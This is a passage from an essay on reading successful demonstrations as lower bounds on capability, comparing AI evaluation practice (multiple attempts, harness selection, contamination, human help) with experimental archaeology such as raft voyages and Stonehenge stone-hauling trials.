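This helps only if someone can recognise the success. A model that is trying to open a locked file gets a clear signal when the file opens, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. With the timber-yard question, 32 attempts may produce a dozen different totals, with nothing to show which is right. A user who picks one of the attempts at random has a 5 per cent chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt.

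Even a fairly good checker may not help as much as people expect. Suppose it accepts every right answer and one in ten of the wrong ones. If about 5 of every 100 answers are right, it will accept those and 9 or 10 wrong ones. A user who takes the first accepted answer will be right about 34 per cent of the time, not 81.

B therefore has to include the number of attempts and the checker. If B allows 32 attempts and a perfect checker, making and checking all the attempts counts as one procedure, and C is at least 81 per cent. If B allows one attempt, the same data show only that C is at least 5 per cent.

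The formula also fails for an average over different tasks. A model may score 5 per cent on a benchmark because it always solves 5 tasks in 100 and never solves the rest. It will still score 5 per cent after 32 attempts at each task.

A crew settling an island can easily recognise success, because they know when they have landed. If one raft in twenty survived the crossing, 32 rafts would have had an 81 per cent chance of landing at least one crew, but about thirty rafts would have been lost.

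### Choosing the best of many harnesses

Because C depends on the best procedure, testers are right to try many harnesses and keep the one that works best, but it is a mistake to treat that harness's score as its true success rate.

Suppose a tester tries 20 harnesses ten times each, and all of them have a true success rate of 10 per cent. Each harness has about a 7 per cent chance of succeeding three or more times, so the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77 per cent. The tester will then probably report a harness that succeeds at least 30 per cent of the time, although its true rate is 10 per cent.

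Confidence limits don't protect against this if the tester calculates them only for the best-scoring harness. Four successes in ten give a lower limit of 15 per cent, using a method that should set the limit too high at most 5 per cent of the time. A single harness with a true rate of 10 per cent would get four or more successes only about once in 80 tests. With 20 such harnesses, the chance that at least one does, and so gets a limit above its true rate, is about 23 per cent.

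The remedy is to run the winning harness again and report only the new attempts. A harness with a true success rate of 10 per cent will then succeed three or more times in ten only 7 per cent of the time, however lucky it was before. New tasks are better if the tester adjusted the harness to suit the old ones. If a fresh test costs too much, the tester can divide the allowed 5 per cent error by the number of harnesses. This is safe but wasteful, because three successes in ten then support a lower bound of only about 3 per cent.

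Luck also inflates the gap between the best and worst harness, because that gap can't be negative even if all the harnesses are equally good. On GAIA's harder level, Starace reports a gap of 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a margin of error that narrowly excludes zero. Three equally good harnesses could easily produce a gap of that size by chance, but they would be very unlikely to produce the 28-point gap for Opus.

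### The rafts that followed the Kon-Tiki

Capelotti (2001), in *Sea drift*, counts more than forty raft expeditions on the world's oceans between 1947 and 2000. Another count, which runs to 2006, has only thirty-seven after the Kon-Tiki, so even the number of attempts is uncertain. Most of these voyages have little bearing on whether a balsa raft could reach Polynesia. Some crews used rubber, plywood, reeds or fibreglass, and others sailed the Atlantic. The expeditions that did set out west from South America on balsa rafts include these:

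| Expedition | Departure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Little Sisters | 1954 | Reached American Samoa |
| La Cantuta | 1955 | Stuck in a countercurrent; crew rescued |
| La Cantuta II | 1959 | Reached Matahiva in French Polynesia |
| Tangaroa (Peruvian) | 1965 | Reached Fakarava in French Polynesia |
| Pacifica | 1966 | Sank after 143 days; crew rescued |
| La Balsa | 1970 | Reached Australia |
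| Las Balsas (three rafts) | 1973 | Two landed in Australia; a ship took the third crew off near the coast |
| Tangaroa (Norwegian-led) | 2006 | Reached Polynesia |
| Kon-Tiki2 (two rafts) | 2015 | Both reached Easter Island |

Seven of the nine expeditions got at least as far as Polynesia, which gives a lower limit of about 45 per cent on the success rate. The Kon-Tiki doesn't belong in this count because its success is the reason most of the other crews sailed. Counting it would be like counting the high score that led a tester to pick a harness, and the later voyages are like a fresh test of that harness.

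The lower limit on the success rate depends on what counts as one attempt. Tao reports that many people put La Balsa's arrival in 1970 down to luck, and that Alsar sent three rafts in 1973 to answer them. If each raft is one attempt, Alsar had four crossings and one failure, the Pacifica, which gives a limit of 34 per cent. The third raft of 1973 counts as a crossing because it broke down only when it was off the Australian coast. But the three rafts sailed together through mostly the same weather, so they are closer to one attempt than three. Counting them as one gives two successes in three attempts, and a limit of 14 per cent. The sceptics could reasonably doubt how often such a voyage would succeed, but La Balsa had already shown that it was possible.

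Nor did all the crews follow the same procedure. La Cantuta left from northern Peru and drifted into the countercurrent near the Galápagos Islands. Four years later its leader, Eduard Ingriš, started again from Callao, much further south, and got across. The rafts known to have left from Callao all arrived, and it is tempting to conclude that the right starting point makes the crossing nearly certain. But anyone who picks out that group after seeing the results is choosing the luckiest harness again. (The explanation is plausible all the same, because the Pacifica also left from further north and met the same countercurrent. La Balsa started from Ecuador too, and crossed.)

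Failures also drop out of the record. The Kon-Tiki Museum's *Daring ocean crossings before Kon-Tiki* states that all 17 balsa rafts that have sailed into the Pacific from the Americas crossed safely. But the same museum's history of the later voyages describes how La Cantuta was trapped for months near the Galápagos and rescuers reached the Pacifica's crew only hours before the raft sank. The lower limit on the success rate is 84 per cent if all 17 rafts crossed, but 67 per cent if the 17 include those two failures.

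Unreported failures would lower the limit further. Five of them would turn seven crossings in nine attempts into seven in fourteen, and the limit would fall from 45 per cent to 26. Successes can be left out too, as the Peruvian raft of 1965 is from the museum's history, but a crew that gives up in the first week is probably easier to forget than one that lands in Polynesia. Missing failures would change our estimate of how often rafts get across, but however many there were, the seven arrivals would still show that a crossing is possible.

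Heyerdahl's reed ships show the same difference. The crew of the Ra had to abandon it short of Barbados in 1969. Heyerdahl then hired Aymara builders from Lake Titicaca, who knew how to bind reeds, to build the Ra II, which completed the crossing in 1970. The first ship's failure lowers the success rate of reed ships but not C, the best that people could do with reeds, which depends only on the better ship.

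Marreiros, Pereira and Iovita (2020), in *Controlled experiments in lithic technology and function*, summarise a decade of criticism by archaeologists of experiments with stone tools. The critics complain that researchers often run too few trials to support a statistical conclusion and rarely test alternative hypotheses. Some researchers now use machines, such as a robot that scrapes with a stone tool at a controlled force, to repeat a trial many times and change one thing at a time. Sceptics reply that a robot is too unlike a prehistoric worker. Marreiros and colleagues answer that most controlled experiments do not aim to imitate real work, and they blame a lack of money for the slow spread of the method.

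The complaint applies to questions about rates, such as how long a blade usually lasts, but one good trial can refute a claim that something is impossible. Repeating an ocean voyage many times is impractical anyway, because each trip takes months and can be fatal. The French navigator Éric de Bisschop died in 1958 when his emergency raft broke up on a reef at Rakahanga. AI testers can often run 59 attempts at a short task in an afternoon, so they have much less excuse for reporting only one.

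## Deciding what may be used: tools, knowledge and help

Every lower bound depends on a list of permitted means, which someone has to choose. That choice mattered in an 1890s argument about ancient copper disks from Ohio. The disks belonged to the Hopewell culture, but the workmanship was so good that some scholars took it for European. Reeves Flores (2012), in *Experimental Archaeology*, recounts how two American archaeologists, Frank Cushing and J. D. McGuire, made such disks themselves with techniques available to indigenous Americans. If they had used steel punches, their success would not have shown that the Hopewell, who had no steel, could have made the disks.

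The choice was easy for Cushing and McGuire, because the doubters had in effect told them which tools to leave out. Most experimenters have to work out what ancient people had and then decide how far they can depart from it without invalidating the result.

### Coles's rules

In his 1966–67 essay, Coles wrote that "in theory" experimenters should use only the methods that prehistoric people presumably had. His 1979 book, also called *Experimental Archaeology*, contains a fuller set of rules. In substance, the ones that matter most here are:

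- Use materials that the ancient society could have obtained, and methods no more advanced than its own.
- Use modern technology only where it does not interfere with the result.
- Repeat the experiment.
- Do not treat a success as proof of what people did.

The last rule restates the distinction between competence and responsibility. Coles's example is the bronze horn. A player today can get up to a dozen notes, or more, out of some Scandinavian horns of the Bronze Age, but nobody can tell which of those notes the original players used, or for what. *Book Review*, a notice of the book's 2010 reprint published by EXARC, an international association for experimental archaeology, adds that experiments often turn up more than one way of doing a job. This is another reason not to assume that people in the past used the method that worked in an experiment.

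Archaeologists have not followed the rules very closely. Schöbel (2020), in the handbook chapter *Experimental Archaeology*, counts repetition as part of the method, but according to Kent Archaeological Society's *The importance of experimental archaeology*, people do most experiments only once, usually for lack of money. In 1969 Michael Ryder reported on cooking in a sheep's stomach, which he had tried with two stomachs, and a critic attacked him in the *Irish Times* for not repeating the work. Reeves Flores thinks the critic was right about that but unfair to a short preliminary note. One reviewer of the 1979 book complained that it gave a lot of space to projects of doubtful value to archaeology, such as Heyerdahl's reed ship.

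Coles himself became less attached to rules. In 1997 he wrote that the field had "few well-acknowledged rules". In an interview with Paardekooper (2009), in *Reflecting on experimental archaeology*, he said he had begun to think that the field might not need any rules, and that good published experiments would help it more.

### Restricting too far

The 1966–67 essay also contains a less familiar warning. Coles thought that many experimenters restricted themselves too much. Their rule of thumb, he wrote, was the "inefficient, because inexperienced, use of primitive unspecialised objects", such as flint flakes, stone axes and bone shovels. They picked the crudest tools they could think of and used them badly. He was sure that many prehistoric groups had sledges, rollers, lifting frames and even block and tackle, as well as centuries of experience in using them. An experimenter who leaves these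 out has not been strict about the past. He has tested a society that never existed. (Coles also saw no need to dress in animal skins before flaking flint, although some experimenters evidently enjoyed it.)

It is hard to decide exactly what may be used. The small Irish horns of the Bronze Age rarely survive with their mouthpieces. Coles played them without any, because an improvised mouthpiece might have falsified the evidence, and got three or four notes. He thought five or six might be possible with a proper one. The trumpeter who played Tutankhamun's trumpet for a radio audience used his own modern mouthpiece, so his performance shows little about what an Egyptian could have played. Coles's three or four notes are a sound lower bound, because anyone with a mouthpiece could have taken it off, though the bound is probably low.

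If an experimenter is restricted too much, a success therefore still counts for people who had better equipment, but failures and timings can be badly misleading. In the nineteenth century an experimenter scraped holes in two skulls with a sharp flake of glass to find out how long prehistoric skull surgery would have taken. The child's skull took 4 minutes and the adult's took 50, which led to the conclusion that no adult could have survived the operation. But archaeologists have found adult skulls on which the bone had healed, and one person apparently lived through seven operations. Coles inferred that the patients must have had strong constitutions. It seems just as likely that the surgeons worked faster than the experimenter, who was a beginner using a piece of glass.

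Some trials instead allow too much, and time is the easiest thing to overestimate. Coles cites a rate of one acre a week for a settler clearing forest with a metal axe in Upper Canada, or 52 acres a year. Settlers actually averaged four or five acres a year, because they had other work and winters to get through. Coles objected to the idea that prehistoric people had practically unlimited time. A farming village may not have been able to use a method that required people to work on it all year.

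### Modern equipment

Tang (2026) argues in *Thoughts on the Concepts and Methods of Experimental Archaeology* that experiments may use modern equipment as long as it does not become a "key experimental element", a factor that directly and significantly affects the thing under study. Tang regards some use of modern equipment as inevitable, because nobody can go back to the past or obtain materials identical to the ancient ones. It can also speed up the work and provide a useful comparison, for example between bronze from a charcoal furnace and bronze from an electric one.

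Researchers often misjudge which factors those are. Suppose they want to know whether ancient potters polished their pots before or after firing. Careful researchers use clay that matches the original, but many then fire the pots in an electric or gas kiln because they think the kiln is irrelevant. A wood fire fills the kiln with smoke, which affects the surface of the pots. According to Tang, polishing before firing gives better-looking pots in a modern kiln, but polishing afterwards gives better results in a wood-fired one. The choice of kiln would then determine the researchers' answer. Tang offers this as an illustration and grants that fuel and polishing tools also affect the shine.

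When researchers can't avoid modern equipment, Tang recommends that they keep only the results that the equipment did not affect. In one kind of trial, archers use a modern bow to shoot copies of ancient arrowheads, mounted on fibreglass shafts with rubber fletchings, into pork. The shape of the wound depends on the arrowhead, so it is a valid finding. Penetration depth, range and accuracy depend largely on the modern bow and shaft, so researchers can learn little about ancient archery from them.

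This is sensible advice, but it assumes that researchers can tell which results the equipment affected, and the potters in Tang's example could not. Tang recommends being suspicious of surprising results, checking them against what is known of traditional crafts, and repeating the experiment. These checks will catch errors that contradict the accepted view but miss those that agree with it. It would be safer to fire one batch of pots in each kind of kiln, at least once, and see whether the results differ.

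Modern equipment can also make a task harder. Ancient smelters used bellows, which blew air into the furnace in bursts, and the charcoal brightened and faded with each burst. An electric blower keeps the charcoal at full heat, and Tang reports that the furnace walls often crack before the ore has fully melted. An archaeologist who stopped there might wrongly blame the furnace design instead of the blower. Extra tools can also make an AI model perform worse. In one case, a harness with fifteen tools did worse than one with two.

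Some rules allow substitutes for the original equipment. The Royal Astronomical Society of Canada's *Experimental archaeology of observing* quotes a protocol for repeating the work of early astronomers that allows the original observers' equipment "or its equivalent". Whether something is equivalent depends on the question being tested, as it did with the Kon-Tiki's tinned food.

### Three reasons for a restriction

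People restrict the means of a demonstration for at least three reasons: to match a past situation, to make a comparison fair, and to stand in for a real actor whose means are limited. Each reason calls for a different list of permitted tools, knowledge and help.

If the aim is fidelity, the permitted means should match what people had. That excludes steel, but it also requires including the tools they did use, such as sledges. Leaving those out makes a trial as unfaithful as using a tractor would. Cushing's copper-disk trials and the Bavarian adze trials are of this kind.

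A fair comparison of tools requires the same conditions for each, even if the tools were never all available together. The Danish archaeologist Axel Steensberg compared flint blades, bronze and iron sickles and iron scythes by reaping small plots of barley and oats with each. He recorded the time per plot, the number of cuts it took to gather a handful, and the share of straws that came up by the roots. A Viking scythe and one from the Roman Iron Age uprooted the smallest share of straws, followed by a modern iron sickle and then a plain flint blade with no handle, which did better than the bronze sickles. No farmer ever had to choose among all these tools, but Steensberg wanted to know which reaped better, not what happened on a particular farm.

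Even so, "the same conditions" can mean different things. Steensberg's reapers found that some tools worked best with a sweep near the ground and others with a slanting one. Requiring the same stroke for every tool favours the tools that suit it, but if each tool gets its own best stroke, the result depends partly on how hard the reapers looked for it. AI testers face the same choice between one standard harness for all models and the best harness they can find for each. A standard harness is better for finding out which model does more with the same equipment, while separate harnesses are better for finding out which model can do more, provided that the testers put equal effort into each model.

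The third kind of restriction lets participants stand in for somebody else. A well-known case is the Nth Country Experiment, which the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran between 1964 and 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, and China tested its first in October 1964. The laboratory wanted to know whether the next country, the "Nth", could design one without access to secrets. It hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons work, and asked them to produce a credible design using only unclassified sources and some computing support. After about three person-years, they produced a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

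The three physicists stood in for a foreign country's scientists, and the ban on classified information stood in for secrecy rather than for the limits of an earlier time. Their success shows that secrecy alone would not have stopped a country with a few capable physicists from designing a weapon. It doesn't show that such a country could have obtained the materials or built the weapon, since the physicists did neither. Those steps were probably harder than the design.

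If a stand-in succeeds, any real actor with at least the same means could succeed too. The experiment was strict in using only three physicists, since most governments could have found more. But it was generous with trial results. The physicists described a trial on paper and experienced weapons scientists worked out the result, whereas a real country would have had to run the trial or do without. We can't tell how much this help mattered, and it is the weakest part of the demonstration. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because a larger or luckier team might still have succeeded.

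The three reasons can conflict over the same item. Liu and Han cut off web access to compare how well models write repairs, not how well they find them. A company that wants to know how useful a model will be to its programmers should allow web access, and so should anyone who wants to know what a criminal could do with the model, because programmers and criminals both have the web. A tester who bans web access because other testers do may not measure what they need to know.

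### What the performer already knows

Knowledge belongs on the list too, though it is much harder to take away than a tool. Coles thought that experimenters could never reproduce the mentality of prehistoric people and should try to keep their own influence out of the result. In one way a modern experimenter knows too much. In the 1930s the American archaeologist Emil Haury wanted to know how people in the prehistoric Southwest had drilled stone beads less than two millimetres across. He fixed a cactus spine to the end of a small stick, rolled the stick between his hands, added sand and water, and drilled through the stone. Haury had seen the ancient beads, so unlike the first person to drill one, he knew before he started that the job was possible.

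Knowing that something can be done can help people do it, because they persist for longer. This did not distort Haury's trial much. He was testing whether a particular drill could make the hole, and confidence does not make a cactus spine cut better. Every bead-maker after the first had presumably seen a bead, too. The physicists at Livermore also knew that a nuclear weapon was possible, but so did every country they stood in for. That knowledge would have been a hidden aid only if the laboratory had wanted to learn how hard the task was for the scientists who did it first. The same distinction between first discoverers and those who came later limits Sharp's objection to voyages like David Lewis's.

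Modern experimenters can also know too little. EXARC points out that someone who learns an ancient technique from a book or a video learns only part of it, and the missing part can determine the result. Kent Archaeological Society describes how copper smelters discovered that a one-inch gap between the bellows nozzle and the furnace makes the air swirl, which keeps the furnace hotter and steadier and turns more ore into metal. Before this discovery, a failed smelt could lead to sweeping estimates of how much copper an Early Bronze Age mine had produced.

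Experimenters can get some of this knowledge from people who still have it. Cushing had lived among the Zuni and was skilled in many of their crafts. He could legitimately use those skills because his question was about Native American metalworkers, who also had skilled teachers. Excluding the skills would have been another case of over-restriction.

### Contamination

The most troublesome knowledge an AI model can have is the answer itself. Contamination is a model's prior exposure to test questions or answers, usually through its training data. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes many test questions, often with solutions. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict this text better, so the model may be able to reproduce a passage nearly word for word if it occurs often enough.

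Remembering a published repair is harder to detect than looking it up during the test, because a lookup requires a request that appears in the record. If a model writes the repair from memory, the record looks much like that of a model that worked it out.

A contaminated success still gives a valid lower bound on the model's capability at the task tested, but it can't be used to project capability on other tasks. Suppose somebody had posted the answer to the timber-yard question online, and the model had learned from it that 212 long oak planks arrived in March. The model will get the total right at every attempt, without tools, so its capability on that question really is close to 100 per cent. But the tester wants to know whether the model can count planks in delivery notes, and the memorised total is useless for April's notes.

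One remedy is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, and it tended to fall further for models that were better at reproducing the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. So contamination had inflated some scores, but it did not explain the best models' ability to do school arithmetic. Testers can also keep their questions secret, or use problems published after the model's training data ended.

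### Models trained on old text

The closest equivalent in AI to an archaeologist's period constraint is to leave modern knowledge out of the training data. Several groups have trained models from scratch using only text from before a cutoff year. If the text ends in 1913, it cannot contain the answer to a question that nobody settled until 1950. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

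Existing models are far from that. In 2025 Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Each has four billion weights and was trained on about 80 billion tokens, or word fragments, whereas leading models are trained on many trillions. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford introduced a larger model, Talkie, in 2026. It has 13 billion weights, and its training text ends in 1930. They gave it some example programs in Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years later, and asked it to write others. Although it could not have read about Python, it managed a few very simple ones. In one case it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

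Modern knowledge can still leak into the training data, because a library may file a 1960 reprint under 1890, or an old book may carry a new introduction. Levine and colleagues found that an early version of their model contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The makers also have to train such a model to hold a conversation, and if they use a modern model to help, they may pass on some of its knowledge. Questioners can add modern knowledge too. Someone who knows general relativity gives a 1911 model a large hint by choosing the relevant puzzles for it to work on.

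Coles's warning about restricting too far applies strongly here. A small model trained on badly scanned newspapers is much less capable than a modern model, for reasons unrelated to its 1913 cutoff. If it fails to discover relativity, we will learn almost nothing about whether the physics of the day contained enough clues. A success would be informative, because a better model with the same cutoff would also be able to succeed.

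These models also don't reproduce the position of anyone who lived at the time. No physicist in 1911 had read 80 billion tokens of text, and most physicists could do experiments, which the models can't. The constraint reflects what was in print, so it is much better suited to asking whether a discovery followed from published knowledge than to asking how a particular person thought.

### Human help

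The last item on the list is help from other people. Coles noted that an experiment often depends entirely on the skill of the craftsman who makes the copies. With an AI model, a person may choose the problem, suggest an approach, point out mistakes, discard bad attempts and check the final answer. People may also help before the test begins, for example by writing a harness when they already know what the test is like. Any of this help can be legitimate, but the result is then a lower bound on what the model and its helpers can do together.

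Two mathematical results from November 2026 show how much the human contribution can vary. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Three days later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been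 drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis sets a lower bound on what Claude can do with an expert mathematician, Alpöge, guiding it. It doesn't set one for Claude alone, for Claude with a guide who knows no number theory, or for Alpöge alone. By his account, Alpöge could no longer keep up during the last stretch. If he contributed little from that point on, then Claude can finish such a proof unaided once it has a good approach. We can't tell from the success whether choosing the approach was the easy part or the hard part.

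The spanning-tree result comes much closer to a bound on the model alone. According to the authors, Astra can produce the main ideas for a solution to a famous open problem when somebody states the problem and otherwise intervenes little. But they also verified the work, which counts as help if it separated a right answer from wrong ones. If Astra produced one method and it was correct, their checking only confirmed the result, but if it produced twenty and they found the one that worked, their judgement was part of the procedure. Alpöge's proof needed less human checking because it came in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

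Both accounts come from the people who did the work. There is no particular reason to distrust them, but people find it hard to judge how much their own help mattered. A mathematician may spend a week on suggestions that lead nowhere and then save the attempt with an offhand remark. How much credit a helper deserves is also a separate question from what the model could have done alone. Someone who contributes a small but necessary hint may deserve little credit for the proof, even though the model would have failed without it.

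The way to find out how much Alpöge's guidance mattered is to give Claude the Riemann hypothesis again with nobody to guide it, as one would send out a raft without the tug. But the proof is now public, and later models will have it in their training data. A fair test therefore needs a model whose training ended before 20 November 2026, with web access switched off. Companies regularly withdraw their old models, so the test should probably be run soon.

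## Moving the stones of Stonehenge and Easter Island

The contribution of human help to a mathematical proof is hard to judge, but when people move a large stone, archaeologists can count the helpers. That count is usually what they want to know, because a monument that took a thousand people to build probably came from a large, well-organised society, while one that took fifty may have come from a small and loosely organised one.

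Stonehenge has two main kinds of stone. The sarsens are blocks of hard sandstone, probably from the Marlborough Downs about 30 kilometres to the north. The Past's *Like a rolling stone* reports laser-scan estimates of about four tonnes for the smallest lintels and nearly 40 tonnes for the largest sarsens. The bluestones weigh only about two to four tonnes but come from the Preseli Hills in west Wales, some 225 kilometres away.

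### The Stonehenge trials

In 1954 the archaeologist Richard Atkinson had schoolboys move a replica bluestone by water and by land. Three canoes with a crew of four easily carried the stone along a river, and according to Coles they needed only about nine inches of water. On land, Richards and Whitby (1997) report in *The Engineering of Stonehenge*, it took 32 haulers to pull the stone on a simple sledge over smooth, level grass. Coles reports that rollers, loose logs that turn under the load, worked better. With them a dozen men would have been enough to pull and push, plus another group to keep moving the logs to the front. But the rollers were harder to control, and a photograph held by Historic England shows the sledge off its rollers and the boys struggling to get it back on. Coles puts the replica's weight at about two tons, while Richards and Whitby put it at 1.5 tonnes. A concrete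 block with the dimensions Coles lists would weigh about 1.5 tonnes, so the lower figure is probably right if the replica was concrete.

For a BBC television series in 1994, the archaeologist Julian Richards and the engineer Mark Whitby built a full-size copy of the Great Trilithon, the largest of the stone arches at Stonehenge, which has two uprights and a lintel across the top. Each concrete upright weighed about 40 tonnes. They lashed one to an oak sledge and ran it along greased timber rails, as shipbuilders do to launch a ship. A team of 130 people pulled it up a slope of 1 in 20, and 60 people were enough to bring it down.

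The force needed to drag a load up a gentle slope is roughly its weight multiplied by the sum of the coefficient of friction and the gradient. Richards and Whitby estimated the friction of the grease at 0.05, and the gradient was also 0.05, so the moving stone needed a pull of about 2 tonnes against friction and another 2 tonnes against the slope. Starting it took about 6 tonnes, because the weight of the resting stone squeezed out the grease and the sledge stuck. The grease was a modern Shell product. Tallow, an animal fat that the builders could have made, has a coefficient of about 0.1, which raises the pull on a moving stone from 4 tonnes to 6. Increasing the crew of 130 by the same proportion gives 195, close to Richards and Whitby's prehistoric figure of 200.

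The most ambitious trial, in 2000, failed. That April, Menter Preseli, a Welsh rural development organisation, set out to move a three-ton bluestone the whole 240 miles to Stonehenge, by sledge to the coast and then by boat. The Independent's *Rock ends up in a hard place instead of Stonehenge* lists the setbacks. A lorry had to carry the stone over some of the harder ground, and thieves stole the sledge. At sea, two curraghs, copies of Stone Age boats, covered four miles in several hours as the wind rose. The crews turned back, and the stone slipped off its cradle and sank.

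In late July, Hellier (2000) conceded in *Millennium Stone Saga* that the organisers had used modern technology several times, including to winch the stone out of the sea, but still wrote that they had "demonstrated that Neolithic peoples could have dragged the stones to Wiltshire". The stone was still far from Wiltshire. Watson-Smyth (2000) reported in *Stonehenge project postponed for a year* that in October it was on the quayside at Milford Haven, having travelled only a few miles in seven months. It never reached Stonehenge. According to *How not to move a bluestone monolith* (2017), it ended up in Wales's national botanic garden, still on its sledge.

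On 23 May 2016 Barney Harris, a doctoral student at University College London, ran a much smaller test in a London square. His volunteers lashed a one-tonne block to a sycamore sledge and pulled it along a short, flat track of fixed birch logs. Live Science's *Heave-Ho! Stonehenge Experiment May Show How Monument Was Built* reports that ten people were enough to move the block about three metres every five seconds.

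In March 2018, visitors to Stonehenge hauled a four-tonne block of Purbeck limestone over muddy ground at the visitor centre. According to English Heritage's *Building Stonehenge Was One Long Celebration* (2018), groups of 40 to 50 were to move the stone with ropes and rollers, then help raise it in a hole dug beforehand. The stone moved slowly at first, then faster.

### The minimum number of people

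Harris's experiment showed that ten people were enough to move the stone, just as the Kon-Tiki's thousand litres of water were enough. Nine people, or even seven, might also have managed it. Harris told Live Science that experiments like his can really tell us only "the minimum number of people involved", but taken strictly, this is wrong. To find the minimum, he would have had to remove people one at a time until the stone stopped moving, and to repeat the test, since a crew that fails on one pull may succeed on the next. Even then, the result would hold only for those students with that sledge on that track.

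Harris may have meant, more sensibly, that builders with hills to cross would have needed at least as many people as he did, since his ground was flat and his track was good. But this holds only if the builders were no stronger, more practised or better equipped than a group of students on a first attempt, and they may well have been all three. Harris's own forecast is a reason for caution, since he had calculated that the job would take at least 15 people.

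Richards and Whitby also mistake the number of people they used for the minimum needed. They conclude that "a minimum labour force of approximately 130" can move a 40-tonne load up a 1 in 20 slope. They had calculated that they needed 200 people, and 200 volunteered, but only 130 were available on the day. If 160 had come, they might well have reported 160 as the minimum.

The team of 130 pulled with a force of at most about 6 tonnes, or 46 kilograms each. Once the stone was moving, it needed only about 4 tonnes, which roughly 87 people pulling equally hard could have supplied. The others were needed only to get it started. Richards suggests that the builders could have sent a smaller stone along with a large one and used it to bump the large one into motion. Nobody tried this in 1994, but if it works, the minimum team for that slope could be well under 130.

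### From a London lawn to the Welsh hills

Harris estimated that about 20 people could bring a two-ton bluestone from Wales. This is ten people per ton, the same as on the lawn, so the estimate adds nobody for the hills. The number of extra people needed on a hill depends on the friction. If the sledge on its bare logs had a coefficient of 0.3, which is plausible for wood on wood, a slope of 1 in 10 would raise the pull from 0.3 to 0.4 of the load, and the crew would have to grow from 20 to 27. A slope of 1 in 5 would require 33. Twenty might still be enough if the ten students had plenty of strength to spare, and their speed suggests that they had some. Archaeology Magazine quotes Harris as conceding that the ground was flat but adding that "this kind of system works well on rough terrain", which may be true but was not tested in his trial.

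A short trial is an even worse guide to speed over a long journey than to crew size. Three metres in five seconds is a little over two kilometres an hour. At that pace, a crew hauling for eight hours a day would get from the Preseli Hills to Stonehenge in about two weeks. The Independent reported that 40 of the volunteers who hauled a stone across Welsh countryside in 2000 moved it one mile in a day, when they had hoped for three. They used a greased sledge, and each had less weight to pull than Harris's students. At a mile a day, the same journey would take 140 days. A spokesman blamed a shortage of volunteers, so a larger team might have gone faster. Still, a crew that has to prepare the route, deal with slopes and rest will be slower than one making a short pull on a lawn.

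Judged against the 1994 trial, small trials overestimate the crew needed to move a sarsen at least twofold. At Harris's ten people per tonne, a 40-tonne stone needs 400. Atkinson's sledge took 21 people per tonne, which implies about 850, and his published estimate was higher still, at 1,100 people and up to 1,500 on the steepest ground. In the 1994 trial, 130 people pulled a 40-tonne stone uphill on modern grease, and 200 would probably have managed with tallow. The main reason for the difference is that greased rails are worth building to move a 40-tonne stone 30 kilometres but are hardly needed to move a small stone a short distance.

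Small trials can also make a task look easier than it is. In 2010 Andrew Young, a doctoral student at Exeter, put a four-ton load on wooden balls that ran in grooved timber rails, and seven people pushed it easily. Simple scaling gives 70 people for a 40-ton sarsen. But Whitby told Ravilious (2010), in *Stonehenge Built With Balls?*, that under 30 or 40 tons the balls would bite into the timber and might split it. If so, no number of people would be enough. Young thought that seasoned oak, which he could not afford, would have made the rails stronger. Rollers have a similar weakness. Richards and Whitby explain that on uneven ground, the whole weight of a heavy load may rest on one or two logs, which then jam.

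Pulling force does not grow in proportion to crew size either. In tests with teams of eight, Richards and Whitby found that each person could pull with a force of about their own weight. They assumed that a team of 200 would be only half as efficient, because so many people find it hard to pull together. They call direct extrapolation from small trials "unwise", and the examples above suggest that we can't predict whether it will give an overestimate or an underestimate.

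### Easter Island

Easter Island has nearly a thousand stone statues, the moai, the tallest almost ten metres high. On average they ended up about ten kilometres from where islanders carved them. In the 1950s Heyerdahl organised a trial in which 180 people pulled a 12-tonne statue. *Statues puzzle solved?*, a 1986 Associated Press report by Boudreax, describes the statue as lying on rolling logs. Coles says the team moved it "without much difficulty", so the job probably needed fewer than 180 people.

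In 1986 Heyerdahl returned to Easter Island with Pavel Pavel, a Czech engineer who believed the islanders had moved the statues upright. The crew tied ropes to a statue's head and base. One group tilted the statue to one side, the other pulled the raised edge of the base forward a few centimetres, and then they did the same on the other side. The statue advanced six metres in less than an hour. Boudreax gives its weight as 8 tonnes and the crew as 20 men, while the Kon-Tiki Museum's *Easter Island, 1986-1988* gives 15 tons and 16 residents. By either account, each person moved several times as much stone as in the 1950s.

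The American archaeologists Carl Lipo and Terry Hunt tried again in 2012 with a concrete replica, on a smooth path in Hawaii. It weighed 4.35 tonnes, and they copied its shape from the statues abandoned along the island's old roads. Those statues lean forward and have wide, D-shaped bases. Callaway reports in *Easter Island Statues Might Have Been "Walked" Out of Quarry* that the team got the replica to move properly only after "several trying days". Then 18 people with three ropes walked it 100 metres in 40 minutes. Two groups rocked it from side to side while a third held it from behind to stop it falling forward.

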